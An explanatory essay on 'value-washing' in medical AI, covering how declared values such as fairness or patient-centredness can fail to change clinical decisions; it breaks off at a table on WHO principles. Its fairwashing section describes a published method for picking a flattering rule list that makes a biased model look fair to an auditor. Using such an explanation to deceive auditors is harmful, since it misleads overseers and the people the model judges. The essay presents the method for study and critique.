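# Value-washing in AI ethics: when declared values do not change clinical practice

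## What value-washing means and how to recognise it

Value-washing means gaining trust, sales or regulatory approval from a declared value that does not change the decisions it is about. A declared value is a principle that an organisation publicly says governs its product or conduct. Makers, buyers and regulators of medical artificial intelligence (AI) declare many values, such as safety, fairness and respect for patients. The decisions here are clinical ones, such as which tests a patient gets, which treatments doctors give or refuse, and how much time anyone spends on review.

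Take a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. One AI system, which a hospital has shaped to its own needs, recommends an MRI scan because it could rule out rare but serious conditions. Another, which an insurer has tuned, recommends watchful waiting and suggests that physical therapy could speed recovery. The example comes from a 2026 proposal for labels that would show the values in clinical AI tools. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School led that work, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*

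Doctors could defend either recommendation, and each suits the organisation behind it. The hospital works on fee-for-service, which pays for every scan and procedure regardless of necessity or outcome (*Driving Transparency and Efficiency in Value-Based Care Through Bundled Episodes and Technology*). Insurers have the opposite incentive and commonly require a cheaper image, such as an X-ray, before they will approve an MRI. Payment seems to affect back care even without AI. *Trends in Low-Value Care Following a Payer-Initiated Audit and Feedback Intervention*, a study of about 70 hospitals, found a worse trend in low-value back-pain treatment under fee-for-service than under a fixed overall budget. Asking an AI whether a patient needs a scan is also realistic. In August 2026, researchers gave Claude and ChatGPT the details of real patients and asked whether a scan of the lower spine was appropriate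 (*Appropriateness of Lumbar Spine Magnetic Resonance Imaging Requests*).

Both the hospital and the insurer could sell their system as "patient-centred", and it would be hard to prove either of them wrong. Four questions help to show whether such a claim amounts to value-washing:

1. Is the declared value specific enough to be broken?
2. Does some document, label or procedure present it as met?
3. Did the relevant decisions change compared with what would have happened anyway?
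4. Did someone gain trust, sales or lighter regulation from it?

The signs of value-washing are that someone presents a value as met, whoever declared it gains, and decisions do not change. The charge can be proved only if the value is specific enough for a decision to contradict it. No recommendation about the man's back could contradict "patient-centred", but an auditor could test "The system gives the same advice whoever pays for it" by running the same patient through both systems. Most published values are of the vaguer kind. *Values and Principles* (2026), a guide to AI governance in academic medical centres, observes that every centre with a published framework lists roughly the same values, and that a centre can publish a principle of transparency while deploying tools with no documentation of their training data.

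The document or label matters because it is what outsiders see. Edward Harcourt, a philosopher at Oxford, describes ethics washing as the use of a "meaningless kitemark" (a kitemark is a British stamp of product quality). *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (Harcourt, 2026) compares it to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor.

Whether decisions changed is the hardest thing to establish, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened anyway. A hospital that orders fewer back scans after buying a "patient-centred" system may already have been ordering fewer every year. But a clinic that has always respected its patients' choices, and later says so in a policy, will show no change, so unchanged practice counts against an organisation only if it fell short of the value to begin with.

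Gains from declaring values are easier to find, but they prove less. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reports that companies market "value-aligned" AI to governments, and that one parliament chose an Anthropic system because the company claimed its training method had aligned the system with human values. This shows that Anthropic benefited from the claim, but not whether the claim was empty.

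### Three causes of the same gap

A gap between a declared value and practice can come from deliberate deception, as when a company advertises a product knowing that it does not work as described. Much of the older literature on corporate "washing" assumes the deception is deliberate. Seele and Schultz (2022), in *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing*, list deliberate strategy among the field's core assumptions.

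The same gap can open unintentionally through decoupling, a lasting separation between an organisation's formal policy and its daily work. A policy may have no effect even if the people who wrote it were sincere. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes companies in which ethics is reduced to values pages and principles documents, while product roadmaps, release cycles and partnerships drive decisions. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) points out that ethics staff in such companies depend on senior management's approval and company money, which tends to make their work conservative.

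Some sincere attempts to act on a value also fail. Until 2021, guidelines told doctors to adjust a standard estimate of kidney function according to whether the patient was Black. The adjustment was meant to make the estimate more accurate, but it also raised the estimate for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier on paper. From 2020, major hospitals challenged it, partly out of concern that it delayed eligibility for transplants. A national task force then recommended a new equation without race, as Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) recount in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*. The old equation was not an empty gesture, because it changed decisions. People used it in good faith to pursue a value, but it may have disadvantaged some of the patients it was meant to help.

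Intent matters for blame. A regulator has reason to punish a liar, to make a decoupled organisation give its ethics staff some authority, and to ask a sincere one for better testing. Intent matters very little for the patient, because someone who joins a transplant list a year late has lost that year whatever the people responsible intended. The four questions leave out motive for this reason, and also because outsiders can observe what an organisation does but rarely what it intended.

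"Washing" is an accusation, so a sincere attempt that fails deserves a gentler word at first. But if an organisation learns that its declared value is not affecting patient care and keeps using that value to gain trust, it has moved closer to lying, however sincere it was at the start.

### Neighbouring terms

"Value-washing" has no settled scholarly use. In a 2024 Japan Times commentary, Philip Sugai and Heather Young mention companies "accused of 'value washing'" over misleading claims to benefit employees, society or other stakeholders. The established academic term is "ethics washing", and several others have similar meanings.

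Greenwashing is the oldest of the "washing" terms. The biologist Jay Westerveld coined it in 1986 to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the planet when, as Seele and Schultz retell it, the hotels wanted to reduce their laundry bills. Reusing towels does save water, but the hotels misled guests by suggesting that concern for the environment lay behind a decision they would have made anyway to cut costs.

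Machinewashing applies the idea to AI. Obradovich, Powers and colleagues, in *Beware corporate ‘machinewashing’ of AI*, used the term for public relations campaigns that create an illusion of positive change "without the verifiable reality". They wondered about initiatives such as the ethics panel of the German software company SAP, which included a theologian and a bioethicist. Seele and Schultz later widened the term to cover misleading actions, such as covert lobbying against stricter rules, as well as misleading words. They note that writers often use it interchangeably with ethics washing.

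AI washing means making false or exaggerated claims about whether a product uses AI or how well that AI works. A typical example in Elsayed (2026), *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, is a company that rebrands an ordinary rules-based workflow as "AI-powered". Elsayed also counts ethics pledges with no policy, board or audits behind them as AI washing, which blurs its distinction from value-washing. The distinction is worth keeping because a hospital tool can use real AI, be as accurate as advertised, and still carry a declared value that does not change clinical practice.

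Fairwashing is the most technical of these terms, and the only one that comes with a working demonstration. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use the word for convincing people, wrongly, that a machine learning model meets some ethical standard. In practice it means making a biased model look fair. They imagined a company with a biased model whose workings are hidden, facing an auditor who wants an explanation. The company cannot show the real model, or does not want to, so it offers a short list of if-then rules that gives nearly the same answers. Many such lists exist, and the trick is to pick a flattering one. Their program scores each candidate by the formula

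(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

where error is the share of cases in which the list disagrees with the hidden model, β sets how much weight fairness gets, and λ penalises long lists. Low scores win.

They tried it on 1994 US census records, with a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. They measured unfairness as the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income, which was 0.13 for the hidden model. The best rule list agreed with the hidden model on about 91% of cases but had an unfairness of 0.058. Explaining one decision at a time was even easier. With β at 0.9, the program found, for every rejected woman in the test, a rule list that also rejected her but showed no unfairness among similar people.

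The method did less well on criminal records from Florida, where the best list matched the hidden model only about 75% of the time, a gap an auditor might well notice. The explanations also fitted slightly less well on people outside the group they were built for, which offers a possible way to detect them. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that an explanation can satisfy someone who asks for fairness while every decision stays unchanged.

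### The history of "ethics washing"

Ethics washing is the use of ethical language or structures for reputation without substantive change. An early printed use of the term is in Wagner's *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018), which credits it to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. In Wagner's example, from health care, a member of the ethics team at the AI company Google DeepMind repeatedly told a conference panel how ethically the company acted, and blamed the British government for DeepMind receiving the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. Wagner worried that ethics had become "the new 'industry self-regulation'", a softer option for governments that could not or would not legislate. Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for distinguishing serious efforts from the rest, including independent outside oversight and a clear statement of what happens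 when a commitment conflicts with the law.

The term spread in 2019 through Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. Metzinger sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 52 members spent more than nine months writing ethics guidelines. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that 26 of the 52 came from companies or their lobby groups, and four were experts in ethics. Metzinger and a colleague from the retailer Zalando were asked to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, and identifying people by facial recognition. According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed for the phrase "red lines" to be removed from the whole document. The final text contained neither that phrase nor "non-negotiable", and referred instead to "tensions" that developers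 should weigh and document.

In terms of the four questions, the edit removed the part that a company could have broken and left a document that nobody had to obey. Someone also gained, at least in time, because the group had put its discussion of legislation on hold so that the ethics guidelines would be ready. In an opinion piece that Seele and Schultz quote, Metzinger charged that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time" and to prevent or delay effective regulation. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) contained a similar warning about company money in universities.

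This is one insider's account, though Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, said much the same about the red lines. At least one cut came from academics rather than industry. A section on long-term risks was removed because Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if it stayed. In extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *“Ethics washing” made in Europe*, Metzinger calls the guidelines "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject. If industry did hope to prevent regulation, it only delayed it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans social scoring, which had been on Metzinger's list.

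The meaning of ethics washing has since broadened. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) still tied the term to escaping scrutiny and regulation, while *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) applies it to cases where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". Criticism of ethics washing has also gone too far at times. Schultz, Conti and Seele (2024), in *Digital ethicswashing*, found critics sliding into "ethics bashing", and van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, notes warnings against treating an attack on ethics washing as an attack on ethics itself. Those warnings seem right, because a hospital that fakes respect for patients gives nobody a reason to think respecting patients matters less.

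### Declared values and the values in a model's outputs

An organisation's declared values are the ones it chooses to state. They may differ from the value priorities of an AI model it uses, meaning the relative weight the model gives to competing values, which observers infer from its choices. Different people are often responsible for the two. Developers of language models hire people to rank sample answers, then train the model towards the answers those people prefer. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's chatbots, about 40 contractors did this work, Yu and colleagues report. A hospital that later builds a product on such a model can declare any values, whether or not the model's choices reflect them.

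Models differ in how aggressive their clinical recommendations are, even with no instructions about values. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models the same two patient cases with no stated preferences and had each model rate the aggressiveness of its own recommendation from 1 to 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 2.0. With two cases and self-assigned scores, this is a pilot at best, but a buyer who had read only the two companies' principles could not have predicted a difference.

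Instructions can also change a model's answers. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a short but healthy 14-year-old boy whose family wants growth hormone, and told it to answer in turn as the physician, the insurer and the parents. The medical facts stayed the same, but the perspective in the answer changed with the role.

The boy's case also illustrates the four principles most often used in medical ethics, which the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979. Autonomy is respect for a patient's own informed choices, and the boy may feel that even two extra centimetres are worth the trouble. Beneficence is acting for the patient's good, which here means the chance of some added height. Nonmaleficence is avoiding harm, and the treatment involves two years of daily injections and rare side effects. Justice is the fair sharing of benefits and burdens, and an insurer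 could say that the money would do more for someone else.

Beauchamp and Childress did not rank their four principles, so an organisation can usually find one to support whatever it already planned to do. A hospital that scans a man's back can appeal to beneficence, while an insurer that makes him wait can appeal to justice or to the harm of needless treatment. A declaration that names all four principles without saying which gives way, and when, is therefore very hard to break.

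## Why declared values turn into labels and checklists

Even a declaration that is hard to break has to become something staff can do, usually a form, a committee, a label or a checklist. At least five processes can leave these in place without changing patients' care. Several can occur at once in the same hospital, and most can happen without anyone lying.

### Vague principles leave the hard choice open

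When companies, governments and universities write principles together, they choose words that all of them can accept, such as "fairness" and "dignity". Philosophers call these essentially contested concepts because reasonable people disagree about what they require. Later, a developer at a company with a product to sell usually has to decide what fairness means for a particular tool. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, describes this as postponing the truly difficult part of ethics.

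Choosing what counts as fair can be a dilemma for the developer. In an invented example, a tool flags patients who may have a serious disease in two groups of 1,000 people. The disease affects 200 people in the first group and 100 in the second. The tool catches 80% of the sick people in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy ones, so its maker can call it fair because its error rates are identical. But it produces 160 correct flags and 80 false ones in the first group, against 80 correct and 90 false in the second. A critic can call the same tool unfair because a flag is right two times in three in the first group and less than half the time in the second. As long as the disease is more common in one group and the tool raises some false alarms, no adjustment can equalise both the error rates and the reliability of a flag.

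Those are two of the possible measures. In *The unmet promise of trustworthy AI in healthcare*, Bürger, Amann and colleagues (2024) count more than 20 fairness metrics, some of which conflict. A company can therefore declare fairness before choosing how to measure it. Munn (2022) argues in *The uselessness of AI ethics* that a company need not even look for a convenient ethical framework, because it can define a word like "justice" to suit a product it has already designed.

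Medicine's principles are just as vague, but Mittelstadt argues that they work better because the profession supports and enforces them. Doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to act in their patients' interest. They can draw on a long history of codes, many rewritten after scandals. Ethics committees and professional boards turn principles into rules for particular cases, and doctors who break the rules can be sued or lose their licence to practise. Software developers have much less of this. A professional body for computing can expel members, but in most countries they can keep working because the job needs no licence.

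Some of that has changed since 2019, notably with the EU's AI Act. The comparison still matters for hospitals because clinical AI involves both professions. Unlike the doctor who acts on a flag, the developer who decided how sick a patient must be to trigger it usually has no licence to lose.

In health care, "trustworthy" may be the vague word that matters most. Bürger and colleagues argue that guidelines for trustworthy AI lack an operational definition, one that names the tests or observations anyone could use to tell whether a system qualifies. One result is honest confusion, in which people start to treat trust as good in itself, although trusting a tool that fails on new patients is as much a mistake as distrusting one that works. A review they cite found only one guideline that explicitly warned against too much trust.

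Vague guidelines also make abuse easier. If nobody has said what would make a tool untrustworthy, a company can call its tool trustworthy with little fear of contradiction. It can also benefit from the credibility of more careful work. Bürger and colleagues describe the Z-inspection process, in which a team from several disciplines examines an AI system against the EU's guidelines, and they worry that others will claim similar success without the same rigour. Their article is a position paper and does not show how often companies do this. The Z-inspection example also shows that people who are willing to do the work can carry out a demanding assessment even with vague guidelines.

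### Structures that exist to be seen

A clear value can also fail to change clinical practice. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many formal structures exist because society expects them. An organisation that adopts these structures gains legitimacy and resources, and is more likely to survive, whether or not they help it do its work. The paper introduced the idea of decoupling, in which an organisation protects that legitimacy by relaxing its internal controls and letting its formal structures diverge from its daily activity.

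Suppose a hospital's funders ask whether it has an AI ethics committee. The hospital appoints one that meets every three months, with a respected doctor as chair, and publishes its terms of reference. Two weeks after the first meeting, the radiology department installs a software update that changes which scans the system marks as urgent. Nobody tells the committee, because no rule requires it. Reviewing every update would slow the department down and might uncover something the hospital would have to disclose. Without these reviews, the funders are still satisfied, the radiologists work without interference, and the committee's members can sincerely believe they oversee the hospital's AI.

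Some organisations deliberately announce policies they do not carry out. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American corporations came under pressure to show that they had their managers under control. Many announced programmes to buy back their own shares, but some then invested little or nothing in them. But the gap between policy and practice is not always deliberate. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. They found that firms facing identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap could be intentional or could emerge without being planned.

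Making staff follow the policy does not always help either. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that researchers had focused on the gap between policy and practice and overlooked a more common and consequential gap between means and ends. In the second case, people do what the policy requires, but this does not achieve the goal.

Suppose a hospital declares respect for patients' choices and requires doctors to tell every patient when AI has helped to read a scan. The doctors do so every time, and an auditor checking the records would find perfect compliance. But the hospital offers no reading without AI, so patients learn that AI was used but have no more options than before.

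This kind of gap tends to persist where people cannot easily see whether an activity works. The effects of clinical AI are often hard to see because a patient's outcome may take years to appear and has many causes. Bromley and Powell expect organisations in that position to develop more complex internal structures, reform themselves perpetually, and often divert resources from their core goals. A hospital that cannot tell whether its disclosure policy helps patients may well add a training module and a second form. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) argues that scholars of corporate responsibility need to move from asking whether companies carry out their programmes to asking how those programmes affect society and the environment. Anyone judging a hospital by its completed forms likewise needs to ask how its policies affect patients.

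### Organisations help to define compliance

One might expect the law to put an end to empty structures, since a court can look behind them. The American scholar Lauren Edelman studied what happened after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work, and Edelman (2016) describes a process that ran almost in reverse. It went roughly like this:

1. Lawmakers banned discrimination but left much of its meaning open.
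2. Personnel managers and lawyers told employers what compliance should look like.
3. Employers copied one another's policies and programmes, and managers adapted them to business needs.
4. When employees complained or sued, employers pointed to those programmes.
5. Judges came to treat the presence of the programmes as a sign that the employer had obeyed the law.

Scholars call this legal endogeneity, because the meaning of the law comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to govern. In a review of Edelman's *Working Law*, Hetzler quotes the book's conclusion that diversity programmes are "little more than cosmetic compliance" and often coexist with discriminatory practices.

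Medical AI has conditions that could lead to similar symbolic compliance. *Let's Talk* (2019), which applies Edelman's ideas to financial regulation, identifies three: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries who interpret the law for everyone else. Suppose a rule requires "appropriate human review" of AI recommendations. A software vendor adds an "accept" button and calls it human review. Consultants put the button into a template policy, and 200 hospitals adopt it. When a patient complains that no doctor thought about the recommendation, the hospital can show that its doctor pressed the button and that every other hospital does the same. A regulator who has never said how long a review should take, or how often a reviewer should disagree, will find it awkward to call the whole industry non-compliant.

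That story is hypothetical, and Edelman's evidence comes from employment law, where the courts and the incentives are different. Sympathetic readers have also questioned how far the argument goes. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) accepts that it explains why civil rights law may do little to reduce inequality at work, but adds that managers do not always cause harm when they reshape legal duties. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) leaves open the question of when symbolic structures might be effective. For example, a complaints procedure that a hospital set up for show still gives a determined nurse somewhere to send a complaint, and the hospital may be embarrassed to ignore its own procedure.

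### A proxy becomes the target

Harcourt remembers leaning across a counter at a railway station and seeing "smile when you give change" on a notice taped to the back of the cash register. Customers value a smile because it usually means the other person is being friendly. Once the employer orders staff to smile, customers still get the smile but can no longer tell whether the person is being friendly.

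A measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law. Hospitals face this problem whenever they measure a value through a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. Suppose a hospital wants its doctors to discuss treatment wishes with seriously ill patients, and its electronic record has a box marked "preferences discussed". In the first year, doctors tick it for 300 of 1,000 patients, each time after a ten-minute conversation. The box is a good proxy at this point because nobody has any reason to tick it without having the conversation.

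The hospital then offers departments a bonus for reaching 900 recorded discussions. Doctors could get there by holding 600 more conversations, which would take 100 hours of their time, or by ticking the box 600 more times without holding them. If they only tick the box, recorded discussions triple while actual conversations stay at 300, so only one in three ticked boxes reflects a real conversation. Few of the doctors would think they were lying. A doctor who has asked a patient "Are you still happy with the plan?" on the way out of the room can tick the box with a fairly clear conscience.

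This measure worked until the reward made it unreliable, unlike the disclosure policy, which never gave patients a choice. Some proxies, though, are poor from the start. For example, a US care-management algorithm used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how much care they needed. The same form can also work in one place and fail in another, as the history of surgical checklists suggests.

Success can also make the problem worse. Van Maanen quotes the researcher Jacob Metcalf's warning that an ethics code with real effects can create an infrastructure, and that managing it can take more attention than the commitments behind it. A hospital with a dashboard of ticked boxes needs staff to maintain the dashboard, chase late departments and report to the board. They can spend all day on "patient preferences" without asking any patient what they prefer. It would be better to ask a random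 sample of patients whether a doctor had discussed their preferences with them, because doctors cannot produce that answer by ticking a box. Just removing the box would not help much, since managers tend to neglect what they cannot count.

### Ethics staff keep their posts and lose their influence

The pressure may also come from competitors. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, uses "ethics suppression" for ethical oversight that formally exists but has little practical effect on decisions. Whereas ethics washing depends on whether a commitment has any substance, ethics suppression depends on whether reviewers can still change or delay a product. Reviewers can lack that power even where everyone means well.

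Frimpong lists several ways declared values can turn into labels and checklists. Reviewers may only have the power to advise. Shorter development cycles may leave them enough time to complete the procedure but not to think. Management may put speed first, or may split responsibility among legal, policy, engineering and product teams so that nobody can settle a dispute. Meanwhile, the organisation continues to describe its ethics work in public reports.

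Suppose a company is building an AI system to answer patients' messages. Its safety reviewer asks for six weeks to test the system on messages from people with chest pain. A rival announces a launch, and the company cuts the six weeks to one. The reviewer finds two worrying answers and reports them to the product team. The product team thinks the legal team should decide what to do, but the legal team considers it a clinical matter. The product ships on time with a truthful statement that the company's safety team reviewed it.

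The idea of ethics suppression deserves stronger evidence than it has. Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft through public documents and press reports, and found that all four had visible ethics structures and none had openly rejected ethics. Frimpong acknowledges two limits, coding the material alone and interviewing nobody, but the choice of cases seems a bigger problem. Frimpong selected companies that faced strong competition and already had documented controversies, so the comparison cannot show that competition caused the loss of influence. Showing that would require studying companies under less pressure, or the same company before and after the pressure rose. Frimpong also found less visible evidence of conflict at Microsoft, but still took the company as a sign that even mature governance is at risk. It is hard to see what would count against the theory if both conflict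 and the lack of it count as support.

### A small model of the incentive

Much value-washing comes from honest confusion, but sometimes organisations benefit from declaring values without acting on them. Mittelstadt notes that signing up to a code without enforceable obligations "costs developers nothing" and can bring immediate benefits in trust and reputation. A small illustrative model, in which all the figures are invented, can show when an organisation would gain by going no further than signing.

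Suppose a hospital group promises that a doctor will properly review every AI recommendation before it affects a patient. The promise brings a reward R in contracts and goodwill, and R is the same whether or not the reviews happen, because outsiders cannot see them. Keeping the promise costs C in doctors' time. If the group breaks the promise, there is a chance p that someone finds out, and then it pays a penalty F. Its expected results are:

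Keeping the promise: R − C

Breaking the promise: R − p × F

R appears in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. Washing pays when C is greater than p × F.

Suppose the promised reviews cost $2 million and the penalty for skipping them is $10 million. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $0.5 million, so the group saves $1.5 million on average by breaking its promise. At 30%, the expected penalty is $3 million, and keeping the promise is cheaper by $1 million. The expected penalty equals the cost of the reviews at 20%. A regulator who could not raise detection above 5% would need a penalty of more than $40 million to make keeping the promise cheaper.

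The earlier processes fit into the formula. Vague wording pushes p towards zero because a vague promise is hard to break. Even when the promise is precise, a regulator who accepts a button press as proof of review also pushes p towards zero. Competition raises C because a delay costs more when a rival is about to launch.

The calculation assumes that the group keeps its reward, R, even if it is exposed. If it also lost a $5 million reward, its total loss would be $15 million, and washing would stop being profitable at a detection rate of about 13%. Buyers who cancel contracts can therefore help regulators deter washing.

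The group can also make no promise, which complicates the case for tough enforcement. Suppose the promise is worth only $1 million. Keeping it loses the group $1 million overall, and breaking it at a 30% risk of detection loses $2 million on average. Making no promise loses nothing, so enforcement would remove the false promise without producing any extra reviews. To get the reviews, somebody would have to require them, pay for them or make them cheaper.

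The model treats a hospital group as one calculating person, although the executive who makes the promise is rarely the manager who has to find the doctors' hours. It leaves out conscience and professional duty, which keep many doctors honest when nobody is watching. It also leaves out partly kept promises, false accusations, and organisations whose practice drifts away from their declared values without any calculation. Most importantly, it does not count harm to patients, so an unreviewed recommendation that injures someone changes the result only if it raises the chance of detection or the size of the penalty.

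### The dispute over the accusation

Some critics attribute declared values entirely to calculated self-interest. *From Bioethics to AI Ethics*, an August 2026 post by Biopolitical Philosophy, calls it naive to assume that technology billionaires have a legitimate interest in ethics. It argues that they typically hire AI ethicists to rubber-stamp their latest project while refusing any change that would slow development or hurt profits.

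The broader case against AI ethics principles runs together several claims that can be true or false separately. It can be set out as follows:

Premise 1: The principles are too vague to guide anyone.

Premise 2: Nothing happens to an organisation that ignores them.

Premise 3: Organisations publish them in order to gain trust and avoid regulation.

Premise 4: The effort spent on them would do more good elsewhere.

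Conclusion: AI ethics principles are useless, or worse.

Munn defends nearly the whole argument, but uses "ethics" narrowly to mean a set of moral principles. To support the first premise, Munn cites "sustainability", a word so broad that even the oil and gas industry promotes AI in its name.

Defenders of guidelines reply that a principle is only the starting point. One set of guidelines breaks seven principles down into more than 70 requirements. Defenders argue that a requirement need not contain a technical solution, as long as a reasonable person can tell whether an organisation has met it. Where two kinds of fairness conflict, a guideline can require the developer to choose one and tell users which. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) similarly proposes that internal auditors use a company's own principles as the standard and ask before release how the system might fail to meet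 them.

This seems a good answer to the claim that principles must be vague, but it does not show that they are usually specific. A review that Bürger and colleagues cite found that 75% of major ethical guidelines offered only high-level principles with very little detail. Some of the 70 requirements are not much more detailed. One requires a culture that "strongly promotes ethical behavior", and an organisation would be unlikely to admit that it lacks one.

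The second premise is harder to deny. Munn notes that the outside council Google announced in 2019 to review its AI work had no power to veto or halt a project. Defenders grant that guidelines have no force on their own, but say this is a reason to add enforcement, through law or through standards that companies bind themselves to meet. That is a fair defense of the guidelines, but it is less reassuring to a patient whose hospital has adopted them and is still waiting for the enforcement.

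A better defence of principles without penalties is that they can slowly change what a profession regards as normal. "Doctor knows best" once described medicine more accurately than respect for patients' choices did. After respect for autonomy became a stated principle, doctors had a new standard to judge one another by. A doctor who believes in the principle will also take more care over a consent form than one who only wants the signature, so the principle makes the consent rule work better. On this view, fairness and openness could do something similar for software developers.

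The cultural argument is a plausible account of medicine, but Mittelstadt's comparison suggests that much more than culture was involved. Doctors took up the new principle in a profession that already had licences, boards and lawsuits. The argument is therefore stronger for the hospital staff who use clinical AI than for the companies that build it.

The critics have the weakest evidence for the third premise, which concerns motive. Munn cites the view that drawing attention to ethics was a "genius move" by corporations because it deferred regulation. But a company can benefit from a delay that it did not plan, and the multinationals that Crilly and colleagues studied did not all separate policy from practice deliberately. Harcourt worries instead that critics of bad AI are excusing everyone else, and uses the term "us-washing" for the way people blame AI, or greedy producers, for faults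 that they share as consumers. In health care, a hospital that bought the cheapest system and never asked how its "fairness" was measured is partly responsible for what it got.

On the fourth premise, Munn argues that money and people are limited, so principles divert them from more useful work. Munn would rather focus on wider systems of oppression and on concrete matters such as accuracy and auditing. Defenders answer that the guidelines already include the concrete proposals. In a survey of 84 sets of guidelines, for example, 73 included transparency. This reply rather misses the point, because the dispute is about whether guidelines change what organisations do. The survey result shows only that transparency is popular with the people who write guidelines.

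Even if all four premises were true, they would count only against published principles, not against moral thinking about AI. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) describes "ethics bashing" as reducing ethics to boards and self-regulation, and traces it to three misunderstandings: that moral philosophy is a communications strategy, that it competes with politics and organising, and that it is ivory-tower talk about problems that need practical solutions. Bietti defends moral philosophy as a mode of inquiry for questioning any practice and comparing policies. Critics of ethics washing need this kind of inquiry too, because the claim that a hospital has betrayed its patients is a moral judgement.

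Van Maanen shares the worry about ethics bashing, but suggests that if companies find ethics so easy to misuse, ethicists may have been doing it wrong. Van Maanen blames the habit of starting from principles, and draws on the experience of two scholars, Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who served on an American commission on research ethics in the 1970s. Its members came from very different backgrounds but could usually agree about what to do in a specific case. They disagreed when they turned to general moral reasoning.

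Van Maanen therefore wants to politicise data ethics, by which he means starting from the situation and who has power in it. He takes three questions from the political philosopher Raymond Geuss: Who does what to whom, and for whose benefit? When is the right moment to act? What makes the present arrangement seem legitimate? He adds a fourth: Who should one work with on the answers?

These questions reveal more about the case of the man with back pain than "patient-centred" did. The first identifies the hospital that earns money from his scan and the insurer that saves money if he waits. The second is a reason to act before the hospital signs a contract, while it can still demand changes. The third directs attention to the product's label, and the fourth to patients, who had no part in setting up either system. But van Maanen's method depends on someone who wants to know the answers and is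 free to act on them. A hospital could print the four questions on a template, ask for a sentence under each, and file it with the other forms.

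## What published principles and product labels contain

The easiest way to examine a declared value is to read what an organisation publishes about it, since this requires no hospital visit or permission. A company can include or leave out almost anything in an announcement, but it has less freedom with a product label because every maker has to provide the same types of information.

### Counting words at OpenAI

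*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* traces how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote about ethics between December 2015 and July 2025. The researchers collected 424 articles from the company's website and 30 research publications. A program counted words in 75 groups, with "safe", "safely" and "safety" in the same group. The researchers also read every web article that contained a form of "ethic", and noted where the word appeared and whether anything in the article depended on it.

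Only 16 of the web articles (3.8%) contained an "ethics" word. In 2024, the peak year, the program counted 7 uses of "ethics", 386 of "risk" and 687 of the "safe" group. Eleven of the 16 articles used the word once. The article that used it most announced a new chief compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included "ethics". OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven used the word in the text. "Ethics" words were more common in research publications, appearing in 31 of 180 (17.2%).

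The yearly counts for "ethics" add up to only 16, but the 16 articles must contain at least 21 uses, since the other five articles used the word two or three times each. Perhaps the program left out words such as "ethical". That error is small beside the hundreds of uses of "safety", but other problems could matter more. The yearly figures are raw totals, so they rise when a company publishes more, whatever it writes about. Some of the words also have technical meanings. "Policy" peaked at 143 uses in 2017, probably because OpenAI was publishing research on reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is the rule a program follows to choose its next action.

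It is also unclear whether rare use of the word "ethics" is a sign of value-washing, since a company that wanted to use ethics to improve its reputation would presumably use the word often. OpenAI's declared value is safety, so the test for value-washing is whether its talk of safety changes its decisions, which can't be determined by counting words. The researchers are concerned that the vocabulary has narrowed, with safety and risk displacing questions of justice. That is a fair reading of the numbers, and it matters because a company can discuss catastrophic risks at length without mentioning who might lose a job.

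A count of the word "ethics" can rank companies in the wrong order. One company might find that its symptom checker misses rashes on dark skin, delay the launch by three months to fix it, and report the work as a "safety evaluation". Another company selling a symptom checker might publish 40 pages on ethics and test nothing, yet it would rank higher.

### Principles in hospital AI research

Human readers can judge whether a writer does more than mention a value. In *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues (2025) made this judgment about research on AI in hospitals. They found 673 papers, from a search up to December 2023, that discussed at least one of the six principles the World Health Organization (WHO) set out for health AI in 2021. A researcher, a doctor and a philosopher drew up keywords for each principle. Two reviewers then looked for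 those words in the full texts and classed each discussion as brief or in depth. A paper that called equity "important to consider" counted as brief, while one that described how its developers had reduced bias counted as in depth.

By that standard, 83% of the papers discussed at least one principle in depth. Only 44 of the 673 were about building a particular clinical tool, and those papers had a different pattern:

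| WHO principle | Discussed in depth, all 673 papers | Discussed in depth, 44 papers building a tool |
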